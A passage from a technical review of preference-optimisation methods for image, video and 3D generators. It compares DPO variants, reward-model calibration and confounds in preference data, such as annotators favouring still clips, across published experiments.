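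In *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026), calibration means training a vision-language model's probability of answering "Yes" when asked whether an image is a good match for its prompt. This preserved more of the model's visual reasoning than adding a separate scoring layer, but it fitted people's preferences less well. The training loss may be partly responsible, because it uses the difference between two probabilities as the score gap. That gap can't exceed 1, so the model can never predict more than a 73% chance that one image will be preferred to another.

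The best-supported claim is that an explicit reward model's scores can match how often people choose each output in a pair. For text, developers have measured this and found small errors after a correction. But the error was 0.24 in Zhang and colleagues' test, so a close match can't be assumed. For video, VideoReward's treatment of ties is evidence that small gaps in score mean small differences between outputs, but it doesn't show whether people choose an output 70% of the time when the model predicts 70%.

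The evidence that scores can be compared across prompts is much weaker. VideoReward's separate tokens stop the prompt from changing a video's visual score, which removes one source of error. But it is still an assumption that the same score means the same thing for different subjects.

Some evidence points to a fixed quality level for text. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) trains a reward model to predict ratings and tests whether it correctly sorts answers into bad, normal and good tiers. The best version had an ECE of 5.2%, compared with 26.7% for the baseline. This result required quality labels as well as preference labels. For video, Lian and colleagues' pass-or-fail labels provide the same kind of information.

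Training can ignore how far apart the scores are, even when they are perfectly calibrated. Wang and colleagues describe the version of GRPO that divides by the spread of the group's scores. Three clips with scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 get advantages of about 1.2, 0 and −1.2, and so do three clips with nearly equal scores of 0.501, 0.500 and 0.499. To avoid this, they train with a variant that compares the clips in pairs and uses the results as the reward.

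## Controlled experiments: pairs that differ in more than the target property

A reward can predict annotators' choices accurately and still respond to the wrong feature. Suppose a developer collects pairs of clips to teach a video model physics. In every pair, one clip is physically correct and the other is not, and one clip is nearly still while the other moves. Annotators choose the physically correct clip in 70% of pairs and the still clip in 80%, perhaps because still clips have fewer visible faults. For simplicity, assume that the two features are independent once the chosen clip is known.

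A Bradley-Terry reward model that adds one weight for correct physics and another for stillness will learn the log of the odds for each:

$$w_{\text{physics}}=\ln\frac{0.7}{0.3}\approx 0.85,\qquad w_{\text{still}}=\ln\frac{0.8}{0.2}\approx 1.39$$

In 38% of the pairs, the two features favour different clips. The still clip's reward is then 0.54 higher, so the reward model gives it a 63% chance of winning, and it does win 63% of the time. The predictions are perfectly calibrated, but a generator trained on this reward mostly learns to make still clips. If the four combinations of right or wrong physics with stillness or movement start out equally common, the optimal generator with a beta of 0.5 gets the physics right in 84% of its clips, and 94% of its clips are still.

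If the generator can adjust both features freely, DPO, which uses the same loss, learns the same two weights and produces the same mixture of clips. Both methods learn the confound because it is in the data. Real networks may do worse because they work from pixels, where a lack of movement is probably easier to detect than a physical mistake.

If the two clips in each pair moved equally, stillness could not predict the label, so neither method could learn to prefer still clips from those pairs. Researchers have tested this remedy on video and images.

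### Annotators prefer still videos

*DenseDPO*, from Snap Research, found a bias towards stillness in its own annotations. It generated two five-second clips for each of 30,000 prompts, starting each clip from independent noise. Annotators chose the better clip by its match to the prompt, visual quality and consistency over time. Often one clip was clean but almost motionless, while the other showed the requested action with a distorted limb or some flicker. About 10,000 pairs had a clear winner, and DPO on those pairs made the generator's videos cleaner but less dynamic.

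To match the movement within each pair, the team started from a real video for each prompt. It mixed two copies of the video with different noise, giving the noise a weight of 65% to 80%, and had the generator denoise them. This skips the early denoising steps, which settle most of the overall motion, so both clips keep the real video's movement but can still differ in details such as hands and faces.

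In a third version, annotators labelled each second separately. Clip A may show a better fall and clip B a better impact, and a single label for A would also reward A's faulty impact. If $d_f^A$ is the change in clip A's denoising error on segment $f$ relative to the reference model, the loss for a pair is

$$-\log\sigma\Big(-\beta\sum_f l_f\,\big(d_f^A-d_f^B\big)\Big)$$

where $l_f$ is +1 if A is better in that segment, −1 if B is better and 0 for a tie.

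The table compares the three versions. The movement scores come from VBench, a suite of automatic video measures, on two sets of prompts that require difficult motion. The other scores come from VisionReward, a learned video scorer, on the first of these sets.

| Training | Pairs annotated | Movement, VideoJAM-bench | Movement, MotionBench | Visual quality | Match to text | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
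| None | – | 84.2 | 83.7 | 0.192 | 0.770 | 0.354 |
| Ordinary DPO | 30,000 | 80.3 | 72.6 | 0.371 | 0.867 | 0.636 |
| Matched movement | 30,000 | 84.7 | 80.0 | 0.341 | 0.843 | 0.602 |
| Matched movement, segment labels | 10,000 | 85.4 | 84.7 | 0.376 | 0.863 | 0.632 |

Ordinary DPO and the matched version used the same prompts, loss and number of training steps, so the difference in movement comes from the pairs. Matching restored all the lost movement on the first set of prompts and about two-thirds of it on the second, but it lost some of DPO's gains in visual quality and fidelity to the text. Segment labels recovered most or all of those gains. Human viewers judged that the final model showed clearly more movement than ordinary DPO and was about equal to it otherwise.

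The paper's claim that DenseDPO needs only one-third of the labelled data refers to the number of videos. Labelling 10,000 pairs second by second took about as much annotation time as labelling 30,000 whole pairs. It also yielded a similar number of usable pairs, because over 80% of the pairs labelled this way had at least one segment with a clear winner. DenseDPO therefore requires generating fewer videos, and annotators spend less of their time on pairs that are discarded as ties.

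Segment labels might also have helped because people judge short segments more carefully. To check, the team combined each pair's segment labels into one majority vote and trained on that. The results were almost the same as with ordinary whole-clip labels (0.342 against 0.341 for visual quality), so the gain came from keeping the labels separate. In over 60% of the pairs, each clip won at least one segment, so a single label is wrong about part of the pair.

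Label accuracy mattered more than the number of labels. Halving the number of segment labels lowered visual quality from 0.376 to 0.305. Flipping 20% of the labels lowered it by only 0.008, but flipping 40% lowered it to 0.250.

Short segments also made automatic labelling practical. OpenAI's o3, a general-purpose model, agreed with human choices on only 53% of whole clips with a clear winner. Agreement rose to 71% when o3 judged the clips second by second and the majority vote decided the winner. DPO on o3's segment labels scored 0.368 for visual quality and 0.842 for match to the text, close to DPO on human labels, but it used 5.5 times as many videos.

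### What matching costs

Matched pairs have less variety, which is one reason why matching alone produced worse images. Another reason, the Snap team suspected, is that when two clips share most of their content, raising the loser's denoising error can also damage the generator's ability to produce the good content they share.

The team tested a precondition for this on the image model Flux. They took 5,195 real images, blurred a central patch covering about 6% of each, and added the same noise to the blurred and unblurred versions. Flux's error was higher on the blurred version even outside the patch, and the gap grew with the strength of the blur. In DPO, a local fault in the loser can therefore make its error outweigh the winner's in regions where nothing is wrong. Fu and colleagues' analysis predicts harm to the winner in this situation, though the Flux test measured errors before training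 and did not show the harm itself.

In *Di3PO*, Reddy, Malhi and colleagues (2026) rely on the opposite expectation, that identical backgrounds produce nearly identical gradients, which cancel. They wanted generated images to contain legible text. They used Google's Imagen 3 to generate a wide picture with two panels on the same background, one with a correctly spelled word and the other with the same word with about 20% of its letters changed. They cut the picture in two and used the halves as winner and loser. They used Gemini 2.5 to check that the backgrounds matched and the words differed.

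They used 300 such pairs to train Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), an image model that struggles with spelling. They then generated four images for each of 2,000 new prompts, read the text with character-recognition software and counted wrong words.

| Training | Word error rate, average | Word error rate, best of four images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.2% | 46.8% |
| Supervised, correct images only | 72.1% | 47.4% |
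| DPO, backgrounds differ | 74.5% | 53.1% |
| DPO, backgrounds match | 64.6% | 38.3% |

DPO on pairs with different backgrounds made the spelling worse than no training, while DPO on matched pairs reduced the errors. Supervised training on Imagen 3's correctly spelled images did not help, even though Imagen 3 is a stronger model than SDXL, so the improvement must depend on the contrast with the misspelled images. Matched pairs also reduced the error rate of the newer Stable Diffusion 3 from 67.6% to 57.6%.

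In this experiment, the benefit of shared backgrounds outweighed any harm. But Reddy and colleagues say little about how they built the pairs with different backgrounds, so those pairs may have been worse in other ways. The matched pairs may also retain a small confound. The correct word was in the left panel, so any consistent difference between the panels, such as a trace of the dividing line, would distinguish winners from losers in every pair.

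This approach suits text because the fault occupies a small area and a program can create it on demand. Physical mistakes are harder to isolate. If a glass breaks in one clip and sinks into the floor in the other, everything after the impact has to differ.

### When better physics and the prompt disagree

Training on a pair can also degrade a quality that the developer wants to keep, if the winner is better on the target property but worse on that quality. *When Physical Preferences Meet Semantic Constraints* examines this problem for videos, where physical realism can conflict with matching the prompt. In one example, the prompt describes a slice of lemon dropping into water, but the clip with the better splash and bubbles shows a whole lemon.

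To measure how common such conflicts are, the researchers generated two clips for each of 10,000 captions with a version of the 1.3-billion-parameter Wan model. An automated judge chose the physically better clip, and ViCLIP, a model that compares video with text, scored how well each clip matched its caption. In 51.5% of pairs, the physically better clip had the lower ViCLIP score.

That figure is close to the 50% that would result if physics and match to the prompt were unrelated. A lower score means only that the other clip matches the prompt slightly better according to ViCLIP, so the lower-scoring clip may still match it. In the log-linear example, a feature that winners have in 48.5% of pairs gets a weight of −0.06, compared with 1.39 for stillness. Ordinary DPO on these pairs should therefore leave the match to the prompt roughly unchanged.

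The table gives VBench's semantic score and two five-point scores from VideoPhy-2, a test of physical common sense.

| Training | Semantic score, VBench | Match to prompt, VideoPhy-2 | Physics, VideoPhy-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised starting model | 77.51 | 3.063 | 3.743 |
| Ordinary DPO | 77.01 | 3.073 | 3.755 |
| PSDPO | 78.25 | 3.130 | 3.775 |

Of the two measures of how well clips match their prompts, DPO lowered one by half a point and slightly raised the other. These averages don't support the paper's claim that ordinary DPO causes a pronounced loss of meaning, although individual clips may stray far from their prompts.

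The proposed method, physical and semantic DPO (PSDPO), gives less weight to conflicting pairs, in which the winner has a lower ViCLIP score than the loser. If the gap is $\Delta$, the pair's weight is $e^{-\Delta/0.02}$, which is 0.37 for a gap of 0.02 and 0.05 for a gap of 0.06. PSDPO leaves these pairs out for the first 1,000 of 3,000 training steps. The remaining pairs contain a preference for matching the prompt, which the full set did not. PSDPO probably works by adding this second target, since the full set had hardly any confound to remove.

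Its effects are small. The overall score rose from 0.234 to 0.258, and the doubling of physical common sense that the paper reports is on a hard subset of VideoPhy-2, where the score rose from 0.039 to 0.078. The physics labels are also imperfect. The judge, a vision-language model with added measurements of motion and depth, agreed with people on 76% of 1,000 pairs. Its instructions do guard against stillness by telling it to reject a frozen clip when the prompt calls for motion.

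Other pairs of qualities may conflict more strongly. A developer can check for such conflicts before training by scoring winners and losers on each quality and comparing the share of cases in which the winner is worse with 50%.

### Real footage as the winner

Using real videos as winners creates an unusually severe risk of confounding, because the same differences can recur in every pair. The real video may have natural camera shake, sensor noise, compression artefacts, or the look of professional stock footage. In the log-linear example, a feature that only the winner has in every pair would get an infinite weight. DPO could then reduce its loss towards zero by relying on any one of these features.

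A developer who wants videos to look real in every respect may not mind if the generator learns all of these differences, but one who wants better physics cannot be sure that the generator will learn physics.

Cheng and colleagues tested real videos of human movement as the winners in preference pairs. They collected about 5,000 real clips of daily activities, captioned them with a video-understanding model and used CogVideoX-5B to generate three losers for each caption. They compared their method, RealDPO, with supervised training on the real clips and with two methods based on learned reward models. LiFT uses a reward model to weight training examples, and the VideoAlign run applied DPO to generated videos. The first two columns give scores derived from participants' rankings of the results, and the last column gives VBench's measure of movement.

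| Training | Overall quality | Motion quality | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.6 | 65.6 | 55.6 |
| Supervised, real clips only | 58.2 | 59.1 | 66.7 |
| LiFT | 67.3 | 65.0 | 38.9 |
| VideoAlign | 61.0 | 57.2 | 50.0 |
| RealDPO | 73.3 | 71.0 | 55.6 |

People preferred RealDPO's videos, and it kept the original amount of movement while both reward-based methods lost some. Supervised training used the same real clips and did worst overall, so including generated clips as the rejected examples helped. When a vision-language model judged the videos instead, the methods scored nearly the same, with motion quality ranging only from 90.2% to 92.0%.

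The movement scores are weak evidence. All five are multiples of one-eighteenth, which suggests they may be based on as few as 18 clips. The reward-based methods also learned from different data, so the experiment compares combinations of method and data. It cannot show how much of RealDPO's improvement came from more natural movement and how much from other features of real footage.

Real-data preference optimisation (RDPO; Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2025) narrows the gap between real and generated clips. The winner is a real video that the researchers partly cover with noise and the generator then restores, much as in DenseDPO, while the loser is generated from pure noise. Because the same generator produces both clips, they share its textures and compression. RDPO also compares several noisy versions of the real video and uses the one closest to the loser's partly denoised state, which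 keeps the winner near what the generator would make anyway.

The RDPO paper trained the 2-billion-parameter LTX-Video model on these pairs and tested it on Physics-IQ, a benchmark of physical realism. The starting model scored 24.40. Supervised training on real videos raised the score to 24.63, RDPO alone to 24.71 and the two together to 25.21. Two further rounds raised it to 25.66. In a separate study of a 10-billion-parameter model, people preferred the RDPO version on all four criteria, most clearly on physical consistency.

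Qian and colleagues also compared RDPO with DPO trained on human labels, which scored 24.70. They present RDPO's 25.21 as a win, but that run included supervised training and used 8,000 pairs, while the DPO run used 1,000 human-labelled pairs. Without supervised training, RDPO scored 24.71, about the same as DPO. RDPO's advantage is speed, since the human labels took roughly ten times as long to produce.

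The Snap team's experience suggests a weakness in RDPO's pairs. Before settling on equal noise for both clips, the team tried giving one clip more help from the real video. People usually preferred that clip, so the labels were good. The DPO loss fell quickly, but the generated videos did not improve. The team suspected that the generator had learned to recognise statistical traces of the different noise levels. RDPO's winners go through 40 or 42 denoising steps and its losers through all 50, so its pairs differ in the same way. Using fewer steps for the winner makes the labels more reliable, as Qian and colleagues confirmed with human judges, but widens this difference.

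Another way to avoid comparing real with generated footage is to take both clips from the same real video. In *Discriminator-Free Direct Preference Optimization for Video Diffusion*, Cheng, Dong and colleagues (2025) used the original as the winner and a damaged copy as the loser. They damaged the copy by reversing it, shuffling blocks of frames, or adding blur, colour shifts and noise. Their method, DF-DPO, needs no generated videos or annotators.

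Reversal produces a particularly well-controlled pair. A film of a breaking glass played backwards has exactly the same frames, colours and amount of movement as the original, so the preferred and rejected videos differ only in the direction of time. But video models don't usually fail by running events backwards. A generator could learn not to show a glass reassembling itself and still show one sinking into the floor. Cheng, Dong and colleagues acknowledge that their edits only imperfectly imitate the faults of generated video.

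In the DF-DPO study, 30 participants rated videos from 1 to 5. Motion quality averaged 2.32 for the original CogVideoX-2B, 2.92 after supervised training and 3.93 after DF-DPO. Visual quality averaged 3.12, 2.98 and 3.51 respectively. For one illustrated prompt, training with only blurred and discoloured losers gave sharper frames but impossible leg movements, while training with only reordered losers gave smoother movement but blurrier frames. The generator seems to learn to avoid the flaws that the edits introduce, which is useful if its own videos have those flaws. The study did not test ordinary DPO on generated pairs, so we don't know whether edited losers work better than the usual ones.

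### Winners and losers from fixed sources

Research on language models explains why pairs with a fixed source for each side are risky. Some developers avoid paying for a judge by taking every winner from a large model and every loser from a smaller one in the same family. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, worked out how well a feature unrelated to quality then predicts the label. If a share $p_w$ of the larger model's answers have the feature and a share $p_l$ of the smaller model's do, a guess based on it is right with probability

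$$\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,|p_w-p_l|$$

If the larger model uses bold type in 90% of its answers and the smaller one in 30%, bold type identifies the preferred answer 80% of the time. More data from the same two models will not weaken this pattern. Averaging across subjects can also conceal it. The larger model might use more bold type than the smaller one for mathematics and less for chat, so that their totals are equal even though bold type is a strong clue within each subject.

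When the winners are real camera footage and the losers all come from one video model, a mark found in every real clip and no generated clip (shares of 1 and 0) identifies the winner in every pair.

Curci and colleagues trained several language models on the same prompts but varied the source of the answers. The original dataset, which drew answers from many models and used a language model to rank them, raised the average benchmark score of OLMo2-1B-SFT by 4.8 percentage points. Pairs from two fixed models lowered it by 0.1 points on average. With such pairs, the implicit reward ranked the training pairs correctly about 27% more often, yet the models gained little or nothing on benchmarks.

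The researchers then compared the winning and losing answers. With one pair of Qwen models, the winner was longer 82% of the time. With two pairs of OLMo models, the answers were almost equal in length, but training on them worked no better. On mathematics problems, a classifier given only formatting, such as bold type and hash signs, scored 83% and 100% at telling winners from losers for two pairs of models, where guessing would score 50%.

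This is strong evidence that a shortcut existed, but weaker evidence that it caused the poor results. Curci and colleagues did not remove the formatting and train again, because the relevant features vary by subject and nobody can list them all. The fixed pairs also lacked a judge, so some of their winners may have been worse answers. The higher ranking accuracy could partly reflect real gaps in quality that were easy to learn.

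Their last experiment changed only the variety of sources. They drew answers from nine models, sorted into three tiers by benchmark results, and took each winner from a higher tier than its loser. Compared with fixed pairs, the average gain rose from 0.55 to 1.45 points for Qwen2-1.5B, from 0.82 to 2.00 for Gemma2-2B and from 0.15 to 0.54 for Qwen1.5-4B. It fell from 0.14 to 0.06 for Mistral-7B. Variety helped, but the results stayed well below those with a judge. Mixing sources cannot remove a feature that better models share, such as a habit of writing longer answers.

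### Whether explicit reward models escape

The log-linear example predicts that a reward model will learn its annotators' bias towards stillness, and the video scorer VisionReward apparently did. The Snap team took 10,000 generated clips and made a frozen copy of each by repeating one frame for the full five seconds. VisionReward scored the frozen copy higher than the original in 68% to 71% of comparisons, depending on which frame the team repeated. VideoReward did so in only 18% to 20%.

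*DenseDPO* attributes the difference to how the two scorers calculate an overall score. Both rate several qualities separately. VisionReward weights these ratings using a logistic regression fitted to people's overall choices, as in the example at the start, and people in its data tended to prefer less object movement. VideoReward takes an unweighted average, so the annotators' overall preference for stillness doesn't affect how much each rating counts. The two scorers were also trained on different data, which may account for some of the gap.

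A frozen clip is an extreme case, and a scorer can pass this test and still undervalue movement in ordinary clips. The VideoAlign run in Cheng and colleagues' comparison lost a little movement, although VideoAlign is the same scorer as VideoReward. Matched pairs don't fully protect against a biased scorer either. When the Snap team trained on movement-matched pairs, the movement score fell from 0.680 to 0.622 with VisionReward's labels and to 0.652 with human labels.

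An explicit reward model gives developers a chance to find and correct the bias before it reaches a generator. The frozen-frame test needs only the scorer and some clips. If the scorer rates each quality separately, developers can also change the weights. In the opening example, setting the stillness weight to zero would leave the optimal generator with correct physics 84% of the time, and the share of still clips would stay at its starting value of 50%. A scorer that gives only one overall number has no such weight to change. Even separate scores can influence one another. VideoReward's developers, for example, found that the prompt could alter a scorer's rating of visual quality.

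DPO allows a similar correction, but the developer has to make it in the data. Before training, the developer could find the 80% figure by measuring movement in winners and losers, then give four times the weight to each pair in which the moving clip won. Stillness would no longer predict the label, and the weight for physics would stay at 0.85. Reweighting would reduce precision, since the reweighted pairs carry about as much information as 64% of the original number of pairs.

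Both corrections work only for confounds that someone has identified and can measure. Pairs that differ only in the target property also protect against unidentified confounds, whichever training method is used.

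## Controlled experiments: adding scores to direct optimisation

Even in a well-matched pair, the preference label doesn't show how much better the winner is. Suppose a scorer gives two falling-glass clips 0.9 and 0.1, and another two 0.55 and 0.50. DPO receives the same label for both pairs and, with only one label each, pushes the model to widen the gap between winner and loser without limit in both. Several methods keep DPO's direct training but add a number for the gap or for each output. If omitting the size of the gap is a serious weakness of DPO, these methods should clearly beat it on the same pairs.

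The simplest approach trains the model so that the gap in implicit reward equals the gap in score. The implicit reward is beta times the log-ratio of the model's probability to the reference model's, so with a beta of 0.1 the first pair needs a log-ratio gap of 0.8/0.1 = 8 and the second needs 0.05/0.1 = 0.5. The first winner's odds against its loser should rise about 3,000-fold, and the second winner's 1.6-fold. If a gap overshoots its target, training reduces it.

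DPO could learn the same reward gaps if each pair had many labels, so scoring a pair replaces labelling it many times. Training uses only the difference between the scores, so it does not determine the absolute reward level.

### Matching the size of the gap

Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, fit an explicit reward model to the preference pairs and then train the generator to reproduce its score differences. With $r$ for the reward model's score and $s_\theta$ for the implicit reward, the loss is

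$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{distill}}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\big[r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big]-\big[s_\theta(x,y_1)-s_\theta(x,y_2)\big]\Big)^2\Big]$$

The reward model scores every pair once, before training starts, so the method stays offline and nearly as simple as DPO. If the scores are correct and the data cover every possible output, minimising the loss gives the same generator as the reward-based objective. Real data never cover every output, so probability can still move to outputs that appear in none of the pairs.

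Training on a single label per comparison also pushes a reward model's scores apart, but developers can stop or regularise that training separately, and the scores it provides for training the policy are always finite. In DPO, the beta parameter slows the drift but does not stop it.

To test the method, Fisch and colleagues deliberately confounded summary length with preference. They used an "oracle" reward model to relabel a summarisation dataset, then drew seven training sets of 30,000 pairs each, with the longer summary winning between 20% and 80% of the time, depending on the set. For each set, they fitted a new reward model to the same pairs that DPO used, and used the oracle to judge the results. Distillation beat DPO when the longer summary won half the time or less, and when it won 70% or 80% of the time.

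Distillation beat identity preference optimisation (IPO) in the same settings. IPO is an earlier variant of DPO that uses the same squared loss but gives every pair the same target, as if all winners scored 1 and all losers 0. A finite target alone therefore does not explain the gain, and the graded scores probably contributed. However, the oracle was itself a reward model, so the explicit reward model was well suited to imitate it. On a separate helpfulness dataset with no artificial length bias and a language model as judge, distillation and DPO each won 48.2% of their direct comparisons and tied the rest.

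A version with five reward models did best when the data favoured short summaries. Each reward model learned from a subset with a different share of pairs in which the longer summary was preferred, and the generator trained towards whichever model best matched its own implicit reward. Much of this improvement comes from better data, since the researchers knew that length was the confound and chose the subsets accordingly.

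For images, Lee and colleagues use the same squared loss in calibrated preference optimisation (CaPO), but the target is the difference between the two images' expected win rates. They generated 16 images for each of 100,000 prompts and paired the highest-scoring image with the lowest-scoring one. They then trained Stable Diffusion XL with DPO, IPO and CaPO, using each of three scorers in turn: MPS for overall preference, VQAscore for match to the prompt and VILA for aesthetics. Each percentage below is a win rate against the original model, as judged by the scorer named.

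| Loss | Target gap | Trained and judged on MPS | Trained and judged on VQAscore | Trained and judged on VILA | Trained on VILA, judged on VQAscore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | No limit | 58.5% | 50.6% | 81.8% | 46.4% |
| IPO | Same for every pair | 56.8% | 51.9% | 76.1% | 48.5% |
| CaPO | Difference in win rate | 61.1% | 53.2% | 83.1% | 49.6% |

IPO and CaPO differ only in whether the target varies between pairs, and varying it added between 1.3 and 7.0 points. Lee and colleagues tuned beta separately for each loss, so the overall size of the targets is unlikely to explain the gain. CaPO's gains over DPO were smaller, between 1.3 and 2.6 points. When the training score came from VILA, which scores images without using the prompt, DPO made images match their prompts less well, while CaPO caused almost no decline.

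When Lee and colleagues trained on all three scores at once, they also changed how they chose pairs. The simple method adds the scores and takes the best and worst totals. Their alternative draws winners from the images that no other image matches or beats on every score, and losers from the opposite end. This makes it possible to compare better pairs with a better loss:

| Loss | Choice of pairs | Win rate, MPS | Win rate, VILA |
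|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Summed scores | 57.2% | 71.9% |
| DPO | All scores considered separately | 58.1% | 78.6% |
| CaPO | Summed scores | 61.2% | 75.0% |
| CaPO | All scores considered separately | 61.2% | 79.2% |

The graded loss improved overall preference more than the choice of pairs did, but improved aesthetics less. Giving more weight to the noisier denoising steps, as all these runs did, mattered just as much. Without that weighting, CaPO's MPS win rate fell from 61.2% to 56.5%, below that of DPO with the weighting.

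Nearly all of this evidence comes from automatic scorers. Human raters preferred CaPO's images to those of the released Diffusion-DPO model in 52.0% of comparisons, based on 200 prompts with five raters each. Sampling error alone is about 3 points, so this could be a tie. The two models had also trained on different pairs, and Lee and colleagues did not ask people to compare CaPO with DPO trained on the same pairs.

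### Fixing the level of each output

Matching gaps does not prevent likelihood displacement, in which the winner itself becomes rarer. Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Cal-DPO*, therefore give each output its own target. With $\rho_w$ and $\rho_l$ for the log-ratios of the winner and loser to the reference model, their loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Cal-DPO}}=-\log\sigma(\rho_w-\rho_l)+\Big(\rho_w-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2+\Big(\rho_l+\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2$$

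With a beta of 0.1, the targets are +5 and −5, so the winner should become about 148 times as probable as before and the loser about 1/148 as probable. Xiao and colleagues call this calibration because the log-ratio should equal the true reward divided by beta. But when they have only preference labels, they assume a reward of +½ for every winner and −½ for every loser. A pair scored 0.9 and 0.1 then gets the same targets as a pair scored 0.55 and 0.50, so the method anchors the log-ratios without adding information about quality.

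The targets also leave out the normalising term $Z(x)$. In the earlier toy case, the reference model made the breaking clip 20% of the time and the sinking clip 80%, and beta was 0.5. Cal-DPO's log-ratio targets of +1 and −1 would give probabilities of 54% and 29%, which don't sum to 100%. The true optimum for a score gap of 1 is 65% and 35%. Its log-ratios are about 1.18 and −0.82, which are the same distance apart as the targets but both about 0.18 higher.

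The anchor still works well in practice. Xiao and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter language model Zephyr on a standard preference dataset and tested it on school mathematics (GSM8K), instruction following (IFEval) and science questions (ARC). In the table, "Contrastive" means contrastive preference optimisation, which adds ordinary likelihood training on the winners to a preference loss.

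| Training | GSM8K | IFEval | ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.1 | 3.2 | 58.3 |
| DPO | 21.8 | 10.5 | 61.3 |
| IPO | 27.1 | 11.5 | 60.8 |
| Contrastive | 33.1 | 13.3 | 57.0 |
| Cal-DPO | 34.9 | 21.7 | 63.2 |

DPO made the model worse at mathematics, and the implicit rewards of the preferred responses fell below zero during training. Under Cal-DPO, these rewards stayed positive and kept rising. The contrastive method achieved most of Cal-DPO's improvement in mathematics by supporting only the preferred responses, which suggests that regularisation caused the improvement.

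Adding a likelihood term for the preferred responses did not help on every task. On summarisation, it lowered DPO's average win rate from 64.4% to 62.3%, while Cal-DPO reached 67.5%. Cal-DPO also limits how far the probability of the rejected response can fall, which may explain some of its advantage.

*Reg-DPO* brings the winner-only anchor to large video models, where ordinary DPO often collapsed into grid-like blur. It adds the denoising error on the winner to the Diffusion-DPO loss, multiplied by a weight $r$:

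$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Reg-DPO}}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}+r\,e_\theta^w$$

Under the recommended setting, $r$ equals the weight that DPO's gradient currently gives the pair, so the extra term makes the winner count twice as much as the loser throughout training. The term therefore fades at the same rate as DPO's own gradient, although its stated purpose is to keep training on the winner after that gradient has faded. In Fu and colleagues' condition for a step that does not harm the winner, this doubling corresponds to a $\lambda$ of 0.5, which would be just low enough for the earlier example, where the limit is 0.56.

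Results improved as $r$ increased and levelled off at about this setting. The extra term also steadied the error on the losers, although it applies only to the winners. The method uses no quality scores, so the benefit of a larger $r$ comes from regularisation. The method's lead over others is harder to attribute, because it also switches to real videos as winners.

Those real videos suit the method because raising a winner's absolute likelihood makes sense only if the winner is good. With generated pairs, the same term would train the model to reproduce the shards hanging in the air.

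Penalising a model for moving away from the reference model can also work against people's preferences. *Margin-aware Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Models without Reference* (2024) argues that this happens when people prefer an image style far from what the reference model produces. Its method, MaPO, drops the reference model, which saves memory, and increases both the winner's likelihood and its lead over the loser. MaPO and Reg-DPO both try to protect the winner's absolute likelihood, but likelihood measures how readily the model produces an image, which can be high even when the image is bad.

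### Training without pairs

Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) trains on good-or-bad labels for single outputs, and Li, Kallidromitis and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility*, adapt it to images as Diffusion-KTO. For each image $y$, the method maximises

$$\sigma\big(w(y)\,[\,s_\theta(y)-s_0\,]\big)$$

where $w$ is +1 for a good image and −1 for a bad one, $s_\theta$ is the implicit reward for one denoising step, and $s_0$ is a reference point that estimates how far the model has drifted on unrelated images. Training makes good images gain more than this general drift and bad images gain less. The logistic curve flattens at both ends, so an image far on the wrong side of the reference point has little influence. This limits the harm from mistaken labels.

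Li, Kallidromitis and colleagues took the quality labels for the experiment from a dataset of preference pairs, not from independent judgements. They marked an image as good if it had won at least one comparison, so a poor image that had once beaten a worse one counted as good. This gave about 238,000 good images and 691,000 bad ones.

Diffusion-KTO nevertheless did better than the released Diffusion-DPO model. It won 78.4% of comparisons when scored by ImageReward, 61.8% by PickScore and 51.6% by HPS v2, and people in a user study also preferred its images. Since the labels contained no more information than the pairs, an absolute scale cannot explain the improvement. The shape of the loss may explain it, because a curve that flattens at both ends worked better than two alternatives that flatten at only one end. The released model may also have been trained with different settings.

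A cleaner test needs a property that a program can measure. In *DSO*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025) measured whether generated 3D objects stand up under gravity. They used TRELLIS, which turns a picture into a 3D object, to make 312,000 objects, four from each of six views of 13,000 existing 3D models. A physics simulator placed each object upright on flat ground, and the object counted as stable if it came to rest tilted by less than 20 degrees.

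They trained TRELLIS on these labels with DPO, pairing stable and unstable objects made from the same picture, and with a new loss called direct reward optimisation (DRO):

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DRO}}=\mathbb{E}\big[T\,\omega_t\,(2o-1)\,e_\theta\big]$$

Here $o$ is 1 for a stable object and 0 for an unstable one, and the other symbols are the same as in Diffusion-DPO. The loss lowers the denoising error on stable objects and raises it on unstable ones, without pairs or a reference model. The derivation starts by fitting the implicit reward to the label's value. Because the values for "stable" and "unstable" are arbitrary, the researchers assume they are too far apart for training to reach either. The label then determines only whether training raises or lowers the implicit reward, and the final loss has no scale.

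The test used 780 pictures of 65 objects that were not in the training data. A higher F-score means the shape matches the original object more closely.

| Training | Stable | Average tilt | F-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1% | 14.1° | 73.1 |
| Supervised, stable objects only | 89.5% | 10.2° | 76.2 |
| DPO | 95.1% | 5.4° | 73.6 |
| DRO | 99.0% | 1.9° | 76.2 |

Plain DPO removed two-thirds of the failures without harming the shapes, which shows that relative labels can teach a generator a physical property when the labels are accurate. Supervised training on stable objects alone removed less than a third, so the unstable examples were important. Supervised training and DRO have identical results on two shape measures, to the last published digit, so one row may contain a copying error.

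DRO did better still, and its lead over DPO was about the same with synthetic training pictures (97.6% against 93.5%). Unlike DPO, DRO can use an object even if all four made from the same picture are stable, but the extra examples probably don't explain its lead, because DPO did nearly as well with one-sixteenth of the data. A more likely explanation is that DRO changes the model more strongly. It has no reference model to limit those changes and its gradient doesn't shrink as the gap grows, while DPO used a beta of 500 taken from earlier work on video. DPO's stability was also still improving with longer training.

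The simulator measured the exact tilt, so Li, Zheng and colleagues could have compared graded scores with pass-or-fail ones. They used only the 20-degree cut-off, which treats an object tilted by 21 degrees the same as one lying on its side. DSO therefore doesn't show whether graded scores would help.

With much longer DPO training, stability kept rising but the shapes became much worse. The generator eventually began adding a flat base under its objects, which kept them from toppling. Those objects really were stable, so a more accurate measure of stability would not have prevented this.

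## Controlled experiments: finer-grained feedback

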